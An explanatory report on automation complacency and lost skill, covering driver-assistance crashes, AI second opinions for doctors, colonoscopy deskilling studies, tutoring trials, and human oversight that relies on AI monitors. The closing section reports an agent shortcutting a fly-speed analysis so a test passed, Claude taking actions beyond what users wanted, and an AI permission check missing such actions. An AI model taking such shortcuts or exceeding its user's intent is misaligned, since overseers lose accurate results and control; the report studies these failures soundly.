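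The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction caused by overreliance, and the Philadelphia crash to impairment as well as "overreliance on and misuse of" the system. The distinction is sensible because drinking and speeding are plain misuse, whereas many competent drivers would keep glancing at a navigation screen while the car steers. The San Antonio crash therefore involved an intended-use hazard as well as foreseeable misuse, and a manufacturer that tests only drivers who obey the manual would not find that hazard.

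Drivers' beliefs also depend on the product. In a survey cited by the NTSB, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three makes. Such a large difference suggests that carelessness is not only a personal failing, though different makes also attract different buyers.

The problem continues. In September 2026, a member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on the misuse of Tesla's systems (Claims Journal, 2026, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*). That month, NHTSA also began investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

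### Doctors who see the AI's answer first

Professionals who use AI for advice can at least take their time. Having them answer before they see the AI's suggestion might help protect their judgement. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

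In one group, 27 doctors could see the AI's analysis from the start. In the other, 43 doctors first gave their own answers with the help of ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. Graders who did not know the groups scored the answers:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own answers, before seeing the AI's | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
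| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between AI first and AI second was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% better. The trial therefore does not support the idea that seeing the AI's answer first leads to worse decisions, at least when the AI is usually right and a doctor can score well by simply adopting its advice.

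The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement may be due to thinking about the case twice.

Advice sometimes did harm. In the AI-second group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the AI's answer and fell in 12, or about 8%. The same count is impossible for the AI-first group, because those doctors didn't record their own answers before seeing the AI's. An evaluator who wants to see whether people abandon correct answers needs to record their answers before showing them the AI's.

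The doctors' answers also influenced the AI, which tended to repeat them even though its instructions told it to ignore them. In 58 cases examined by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. A second opinion of this kind may only repeat the doctor's own mistake with a confident explanation. Nearly all the doctors said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident.

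The trial did not measure how well doctors catch errors, because the researchers did not plant any. One participant noticed that the AI had reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F, which is below the usual threshold. It is not known how many other participants overlooked similar errors.

### How to run a seeded-error test

A seeded-error test can measure how often people catch a system's errors. Testers insert wrong outputs into the normal flow of work and count how many of them reviewers catch. Airports already do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags.

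The best source of errors for the test is the system's own record of mistakes, from complaints, corrections and earlier tests. At the pharmacy, these might include a misplaced decimal point, a drug with a similar name and a missing warning. The test needs both wrong advice, which tests for errors of commission, and missing advice, which tests for errors of omission. The errors should also vary in how serious and how obvious they are.

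A second expert should confirm that each seeded output is wrong and that the reviewer has the information needed to notice the error. Testers should also give the same outputs to a separate group of pharmacists who know that some contain errors and have no other work to do during the test. If this group catches 90% of the errors and pharmacists at work catch 55%, the errors are not too hard to find, and the 35-point gap comes from the conditions of ordinary work. Without this comparison, a low score could mean that the testers chose very subtle errors.

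**How often to insert errors.** At the pharmacy, one seeded error every ten working days would double the number of errors a pharmacist sees, while one a day would multiply it by eleven. The slower rate is more realistic but yields little data on any one person. After 100 working days, a pharmacist has seen ten seeded errors, and if they caught six, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. It is better to pool results across pharmacists, since 50 of them would see 250 seeded errors in ten weeks at the same rate. The gaps between errors should be random because people quickly notice a schedule.

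Staff should know and agree that tests will take place during the year, but not know when. Managers should promise not to punish anyone for the results, because frightened reviewers will reject everything doubtful for as long as they suspect a test. Outputs with planted errors must look ordinary, with no patient called "Test" and no odd time stamps. Someone who catches a planted error will tell colleagues, so different people need different errors. The testers should respond to a report as they would to a real error, and explain afterwards that it was a test.

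Prescriptions seeded with errors should belong to invented patients, so that no real prescription contains a planted mistake. A hidden marker should stop the computer from releasing the drug even if the pharmacist approves it, and the testers should test this block before the first real shift. They also need a list of every seeded prescription, a person on duty who can stop the test, and a rule for suspending it when the pharmacy is short-staffed. When the test ends, they should account for every seeded prescription and remove it from the records.

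Some work is too dangerous for this kind of test. Testers of driver assistance can't safely put a stationary car on a motorway, for example, so they have to use simulators or closed tracks. They should give participants a phone and a navigation task, and let them drive for a long time without incident before the hazard appears, because a short drive with no distractions would repeat the easy condition of the 1993 experiment.

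**Counting more than catches.** A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so testers also need the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that people reject. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well people tell good outputs from bad:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose pharmacists catch 80% of errors in the first month and wrongly reject 5% of correct prescriptions (false alarms), which gives a d′ of about 2.5. Six months later they catch only 50% of errors. If false alarms have fallen to 0.6%, d′ is still about 2.5, so the pharmacists can tell errors from correct prescriptions as well as before but need stronger evidence before they object. More trust explains this better than less attention does. If false alarms are still 5%,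 d′ has dropped to about 1.6, which suggests that the pharmacists are taking in less of what they read, and less attention is the better explanation.

Records of what people opened and how long they spent on it can help confirm why someone missed an error. A pharmacist who approved the wrong dose without opening the doctor's letter didn't check, while one who did open it may have trusted the AI's answer over the evidence.

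### Errors that restore attention

The main flaw of a seeded-error test is that it can remove the inattention it is supposed to measure, because people who keep finding errors start looking for them. This makes seeding attractive as a safeguard, but the results are a misleading measure of how closely people watch for errors when none are seeded.

Testers can estimate the size of this effect by randomly assigning people to different rates. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

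| Seeded errors per 1,000 outputs | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 20 | 80% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 1 | 45% |

A tester who used only the highest rate would report that pharmacists catch four out of five errors, but in ordinary work they probably miss more than half. Even the lowest rate doubles the number of errors pharmacists encounter, so the share they catch in ordinary work may be below 45%.

Another way around the problem is to count only the first seeded error each person meets, before the test has put them on guard. This requires many people, because each provides only one result, but it comes closest to measuring how they behave on an ordinary day. Testers can also compare the first error with later ones. If 20 of 50 pharmacists catch their first seeded error and 35 catch their fifth, the test itself has probably made them more careful, provided the testers assigned the errors in random order.

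A company that can only run a short test with frequent errors will learn more from a bad result than a good one. If reviewers miss many errors when errors are common, they will almost certainly miss a larger share when errors are rare. But even if they catch nearly all of them, the company still doesn't know how they would do after three weeks without an error.

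## Measuring loss of skill

A pharmacist who approves a wrong dose may have stopped looking closely, or may no longer remember what a normal dose is. A seeded-error test records a missed error in both cases. To find out whether the skill is gone, testers have to take the system away and see how people perform without it.

A poor test result can have different causes. Some people had the skill and lost it (deskilling). Others never acquired it, because the system did the work while they were learning (never-skilling). Others can still do the task but make less effort. It is easy to confuse these causes when a study compares only test scores.

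### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

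In late 2021, four Polish centres began to use software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before this change with those done without it in the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, when doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

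| | Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the change | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the change | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the change | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. The fall was in early growths. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after it, though these numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

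This is an observational study, although some reports call it a randomised trial. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial called ACCEPT, which compares days with AI to days without it. The headline result instead compares the months before the software arrived with the months after, and that comparison was not randomised.

### What else could explain the fall

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed to workload. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. But these figures cover only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. Total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number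 of diagnostic examinations.

The suspension makes another explanation, a change in the patients, more plausible. Patients in the second period were slightly younger (a median of 59 years, compared with 62), and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist's review of the study, concludes that some differences between the patients probably still affect the result. It also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

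In an earlier randomised trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. In Poland, however, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% rate without it before AI was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have got worse, with the software making up for half of the decline, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The study does not show which explanation is right.

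The two centres that started with the highest rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression to the mean would explain the larger falls at those two centres better than it would explain why rates fell at all four.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors kept practising in the second period, when they did 648 examinations without AI. If the software caused the fall, a change in habits is more likely than a loss of skill. The doctors may have started to wait for marks on the screen instead of searching for growths. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune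 (2025) that overreliance was probably part of the reason for the fall.

The study measured worse performance without AI, which could reflect lower effort, lost skill or different patients. In a published reply to letters about the study, the researchers described it as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Later evidence is more reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, performed by 53 doctors according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre installed the AI continued to improve when they worked without it. Doctors with lower rates neither improved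 nor got worse.

This is evidence against a steady decline while doctors use AI part of the time. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and they left out examinations by novices. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but points out that people who developed the software were on the research team. (It also says that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, although all the Polish doctors were experienced.)

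In the Japanese study, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, doctors could keep their skill and still do worse with the AI on, and the adenoma detection rate would not show it.

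In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to a true withdrawal test. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
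|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth in the last phase, after the system was removed, were 0.93 times those in the first (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, so a lasting fall of that size looks unlikely in Norway.

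Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline might reverse once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors, whom AI did not help, may have paid it little attention and so never come to rely on it.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a smaller effect. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 examinations in each phase, and neither group did that many. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 months between their first and last phases. They would normally have improved in that time, so a flat result could mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have.

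In a much larger American study, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at veterans' hospitals randomly chosen to receive AI and fell slightly at the others. The study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), did not test the same doctors without the devices, and it concludes that the effect on skill "remains undetermined". An accompanying editorial warned that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is taken away, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026).

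### Trials with programmers and online volunteers

Randomised trials give firmer evidence about cause, but they have mostly studied people who were learning something or working for a few minutes.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial of 52 software engineers that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite. The engineers, most of them junior, knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They all completed two coding tasks, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which ran the research. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

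This trial measured how well engineers learned a new skill, not whether they lost an old one, because none of them knew Trio at the start. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked the AI about concepts scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more eager to learn.

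*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers to the fraction problems. After 10 to 15 minutes the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone had three more questions to do alone. They could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

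| Experiment | Solved (AI group / others) | Skipped (AI group / others) | Solved, of those attempted (AI group / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 1st | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Fractions, 2nd | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that skipping explains only part of the gap.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing participants before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

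Fifteen minutes is too short to make adults forget fractions. The extra skipping looks like lower effort, and the rest of the gap may exist because the other group had just practised. The trial therefore measured a mix of lower effort and skill not gained. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day. Participants had nothing at stake, so they had less reason to persist than a doctor or pilot does.

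In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had the chatbot. People who had it but ignored it solved 89%. The chatbot can hardly have caused that higher score, so the results must also depend on what kind of person chose each way of working, and the 76% doesn't show that hints are harmless.

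### Tutoring trials that point different ways

If AI always stopped people from learning, AI tutors would fail. Trials from 2025 and 2026 with school and university students had mixed results:

- **Nineteen universities.** Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design their own AI tools, then randomly chose which classes would use them first. The trial covered 7,200 students. Scores in exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile or slightly above.
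- **High school mathematics.** Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), found that students who had practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it, as Liu and colleagues report. A version that guided students step by step reduced the harm but did not remove it.
- **Tennessee.** Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools where the tutor's instructions were to coach students and not give answers. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as with the same practice website without AI.
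- **Undergraduate coursework.** Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Barcaui, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025). Undergraduates who had done coursework with AI performed worse afterwards, and the effect lasted.

All four trials concern skill gained or not gained. They contain no evidence about whether people lose skills they already have.

The design of the tool and the teaching around it probably explain some of the disagreement. Most instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues made students attempt a problem before the AI gave an answer. These instructors also spent time rethinking their courses, and the trial cannot separate the effect of that work from the effect of the AI. It was also too small to show which designs worked best. An evaluator should not assume that a new AI tutor helps or harms because another one did.

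### Which skills pilots lose

Airline pilots are a better case for studying lost skill, because they all had to fly by hand to qualify. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

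In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 pilots on a manual approach in a simulator and found that flying skill fades without practice. Recent practice was a better predictor of a pilot's precision than total flying hours, and long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less precisely.

Both findings can be true, since a pilot may fly less precisely but still safely. Neither study followed pilots from before they relied on automation, so neither measured the decline directly. Still, the findings support Bainbridge's warning that knowledge fades as well as physical skill. A test of steering alone would have missed the problems that Casner and colleagues found.

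### When lost skill is a hazard

Loss of skill can harm other people only if someone still has to use the skill. That happens when the AI is unavailable, for instance because of a breakdown or a cyber-attack, and when it makes a mistake.

Absence is the easier case to calculate. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have AI. With AI they find them in 34%. After a year they manage only 22% when the AI is unavailable. If the AI is available for a share *a* of patients, the overall detection rate is:

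34*a* + 22(1 − *a*)

This exceeds 28 only if *a* is more than one half. In general, if *b* is the rate before AI, *w* the rate with it and *u* the later rate without it, the system helps overall when:

*a* > (*b* − *u*) / (*w* − *u*)

| Share of patients examined with AI | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 75% | 31% |
| 100% | 34% |

If the rate without AI had fallen only to 25%, the system would need to be available for just over a third of patients. With the Polish figures, no level of availability would be enough, because detection with AI (25.3%) was below the original rate (28.4%). That conclusion would hold only if the AI caused the whole fall, so it depends heavily on whether the patients changed.

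*u* is fixed in the formula, but it may depend on *a*. If a hospital has AI for 99% of patients, its doctors get almost no practice without it, so their unaided rate could drop further. The average would still look excellent, even though patients examined during an outage would do worse than if the hospital had never bought the software. The average also overstates performance if harder cases are more likely to come up when the AI is unavailable, such as at night.

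If the AI makes mistakes, loss of skill is a hazard even when the AI is always available. Suppose the software marks 80 of every 100 adenomas and the doctor finds half of the other 20, for a total of 90. If the doctor's skill fades and they find only a quarter of those 20, the total falls to 85. The detection rate with AI therefore also needs to be measured again after a year.

### Skills that can safely lapse

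People have let many skills go without regret. Few adults can work out a square root by hand, which is harmless now that they have calculators. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for medicine in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They call the process "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort on spotting growths might spend more on inspecting the whole lining of the bowel or on deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is missing or misleading.

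This is a good reply to anyone who treats every lost skill as harm. It holds under four conditions:

- The tool is available whenever the task has to be done, or the task can wait.
- People can notice the tool's serious errors without the lost skill. Someone who can't do long division can still see that 400 divided by 8 is not 5,000.
- Nobody needs the skill in order to learn or perform something else that still matters.
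- The time and attention saved go to something at least as useful, and someone checks that they do.

Calculators meet these conditions for an adult working out a square root. They may not meet the third condition for a child learning fractions, because a child who has not understood fractions will struggle with algebra, as Liu and colleagues argue. Never learning a skill can therefore harm one person even if another could safely lose it.

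Colonoscopy software currently fails the second condition, because when it misses a growth, the doctor usually has to spot the growth unaided to know that anything is wrong. It is unclear whether the software meets the fourth condition. Doctors in Poland may have used their spare attention well, but the detection rates do not show any benefit from it.

The conditions apply to organisations as well as people. A hospital might let most of its doctors lose a skill if a few keep it and can take over quickly enough. That would work for a scan that can wait until morning, but not for an examination in progress.

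### How to run a withdrawal test

A withdrawal test measures how people perform without the system after a period of using it. Usage records cannot replace this test because, as Fan explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), they show what people do with AI and what they produce, but not whether they could do the task alone. Fan proposes linking the records, with users' consent, to independent assessments.

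For colonoscopy software, the test could go as follows:

1. **Choose the skills.** List what doctors must do when the software is missing or wrong, and include judgement as well as handling. A doctor might have to find a growth, decide whether it is dangerous and notice that part of the bowel is still unseen.
2. **Measure everyone before the software arrives.** Without this baseline, testers can't tell a lost skill from one that a doctor never had.
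3. **Keep a comparison group.** Randomly choose which doctors or centres get the software first and which get it later, as Li and colleagues did with classes. Both groups then face the same seasons, staff shortages and changes in patients.
4. **Test without the software more than once.** Do it on occasional days while doctors are still using the software, again immediately after removing it, and again some weeks later. Use new cases of equal difficulty each time.
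5. **Measure performance with the software at the same points.** Both rates are needed for the availability calculation.

The main thing the Polish and Norwegian studies lacked was a comparison group. If detection falls from 28% to 22% among doctors with the software and from 28% to 26% among those without it, the software accounts for about 4 of the 6 percentage points, and something else accounts for the other 2.

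Each real examination provides little information, because most patients have no adenoma to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, researchers need about 810 examinations in each group, and more if doctors differ a lot from one another. Recorded examinations are more efficient, because every doctor can watch the same 100 clips and an expert panel can establish beforehand what each clip contains. Watching clips doesn't test how well a doctor steers the camera, so a smaller number of real or simulated examinations should supplement the recordings.

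Recordings also avoid risk to patients. If testers withdraw the software from real examinations, a second doctor could review the video the same day. In those tests, the hospital should decide in advance how large a decline would end the test.

Testers should wait before testing people who are still learning, since good performance straight after practice can fade quickly. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 middle-school students a final test a week after practice, covering both practised and unpractised material. The benefits of AI were small and uncertain, and clearest where students had to master each step before moving on.

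### Telling lost skill from a dip in attention

A doctor who has grown used to marks on a screen may do badly on the first day without them simply because of old habits. Testers can check by giving people a strong reason to concentrate. In one round, doctors watch the clips as they normally would. In another, on the same day, testers tell them that many of the clips contain growths and pay them for accuracy. Afterwards the doctors work without AI for three weeks and take the test again. The figures here are invented:

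| Share of growths found in clips | Before AI | First test without AI | Same day, with a reason to concentrate | After three weeks without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group, never had AI | 80% | 80% | 83% | 81% |
| Attention has dipped | 80% | 65% | 82% | 80% |
| Skill has faded | 80% | 65% | 68% | 77% |
| Trainees who never learned | 40% | 45% | 48% | 52% |

Doctors whose attention has dipped recover almost at once when they have a reason to concentrate, but those whose skill has faded improve only a little at first and need practice to recover. Trainees who never learned the skill have no earlier level to return to, so testers should compare them with trainees who spent the same months learning without AI. Concentrating helps everyone slightly, and testers can use the comparison group to measure how much.

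Recovery after three weeks doesn't show whether attention or skill had declined, because both can return in that time. The Norwegian trial has the same limitation. Its last phase combined all the examinations after the AI's removal, so averaging could have hidden a dip in the first few days. Reporting results by day or by week would reveal such a dip.

Eye tracking can help explain why a doctor missed a growth. A doctor who never looked at it was not searching properly, whereas one who looked at it and moved on may no longer recognise it. To check, testers can pause the clip at that point and ask what the doctor sees. A doctor who names the growth correctly can still recognise it but may have lost the habit of searching for it.

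A dip in attention still matters even if it lasts only a week, because it can affect patients examined during that time. Warning doctors that the software is off and giving them more time for the first few examinations might be enough to address it, while a faded skill requires regular practice.

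## Checking human oversight that itself relies on AI

People who supervise AI systems can lose attention and skill, just as doctors and pilots can. Many now use a second AI system to review the first one's work and point out problems. The second system can work as designed while the supervisor gets worse at judging that work without it.

### Why supervisors need AI

One reason is volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of Japan's patent office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. An office can't train examiners fast enough to match such an increase, and the paper argues that review becomes "nominal" once the volume stays above what reviewers can handle.

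Agents are also fast. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes five cooperating agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

Finally, the work may be too hard for the reviewer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for paid online workers.

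### Four kinds of help

Each kind of help saves the supervisor some work, and that work may be what kept the supervisor able to judge:

| Help | What the supervisor gets | What the supervisor may stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | A list of faults in an answer or a piece of code | Looking for faults that are not on the list |
| Summary | A short account of what an agent did | Reading the full record |
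| Alert | A warning when something looks wrong | Watching when there is no warning |
| Approval prompt | A request to allow an action | Thinking about whether to allow it |

Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to measure how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck that fly was close to average, so the result fell within the accepted range and the test passed it, as designed. The scientists found the shortcut only because they reviewed the agent's steps and knew how to do the analysis themselves.

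### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose an AI check misses 10% of errors and an attentive person misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that gets past both is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%. Now suppose the person simply accepts the AI's all-clear 60% of the time and checks properly the other 40%. The share becomes:

0.10 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 7.2%

That is more than twice as many missed errors, but still far fewer than the 30% an attentive person would miss alone. The advantage is even larger if the person has no time to read everything, because someone who can read only one output in five misses 86% of errors without help.

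Relying on the AI may also make the person worse at checking. The table shows what happens if the person's own miss rate doubles:

| | Person misses 30% | Person misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Person checks everything the AI clears | 3% | 6% |
| Person accepts 60% of all-clears | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| No AI check | 30% | 60% |

A supervisor who often accepts the AI check's all-clear can lose a lot of skill with little effect on the results while the check is running. An organisation that measures only the combined result could easily overlook the decline. The lost skill would matter when the AI check is unavailable or meets a kind of error it handles badly. If the AI misses half of some new kind of error, 36% of those errors get through with the more skilled supervisor and 42% with the less skilled one. An attentive person working alone would miss fewer than either supervisor working with the AI.

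The calculation assumes that the person acts on every correct alert. If the person wrongly dismisses a quarter of them, about 30% of errors get through, and the AI check adds almost no benefit over careful work alone. People do sometimes reject an AI's advice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that programmers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers', though the AI's suggestions may have deserved rejection more often.

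The misses may also not be independent, because an error that is hard for the AI may be hard for a person too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checks with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between their misses:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If the AI misses 10% of problems, the person misses 30%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.3, then 7.1% of problems get past both, even though the person checks everything. The rate is almost the same when their misses are independent but the person accepts 60% of the AI's all-clears without checking.

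### A person and an AI check judge the same commands

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before most actions. The company has replaced most of these prompts with an automated check by an AI model. To compare the two, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could actually run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the automated check 89%. The full counts follow from the published figures:

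| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| AI check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| AI check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If the misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both the AI check and the testers, but 110 did. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the AI check blocked and 5% of those it allowed. This suggests that the commands the AI missed were also harder for people to catch, although the 5% was only six commands. Adding the testers' decisions to the AI check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

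Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The testers and the AI check judged separately, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they can see the AI's verdict.

The AI check does worse on some real cases. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, according to Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. An attentive user could catch this kind of error, because users know what they meant. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes changes.

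### Trials of assisted reviewers

In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a chatbot from 2023. They gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People were right about 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Some participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

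Jain and colleagues divided the work of checking sentences written by Google's Gemini models between people and an AI. The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and people judged the 280 it was least sure of. On those 280, people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%. Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did much better than unaided people when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. When people saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

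In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Help that suits beginners can therefore make more skilled people less accurate.

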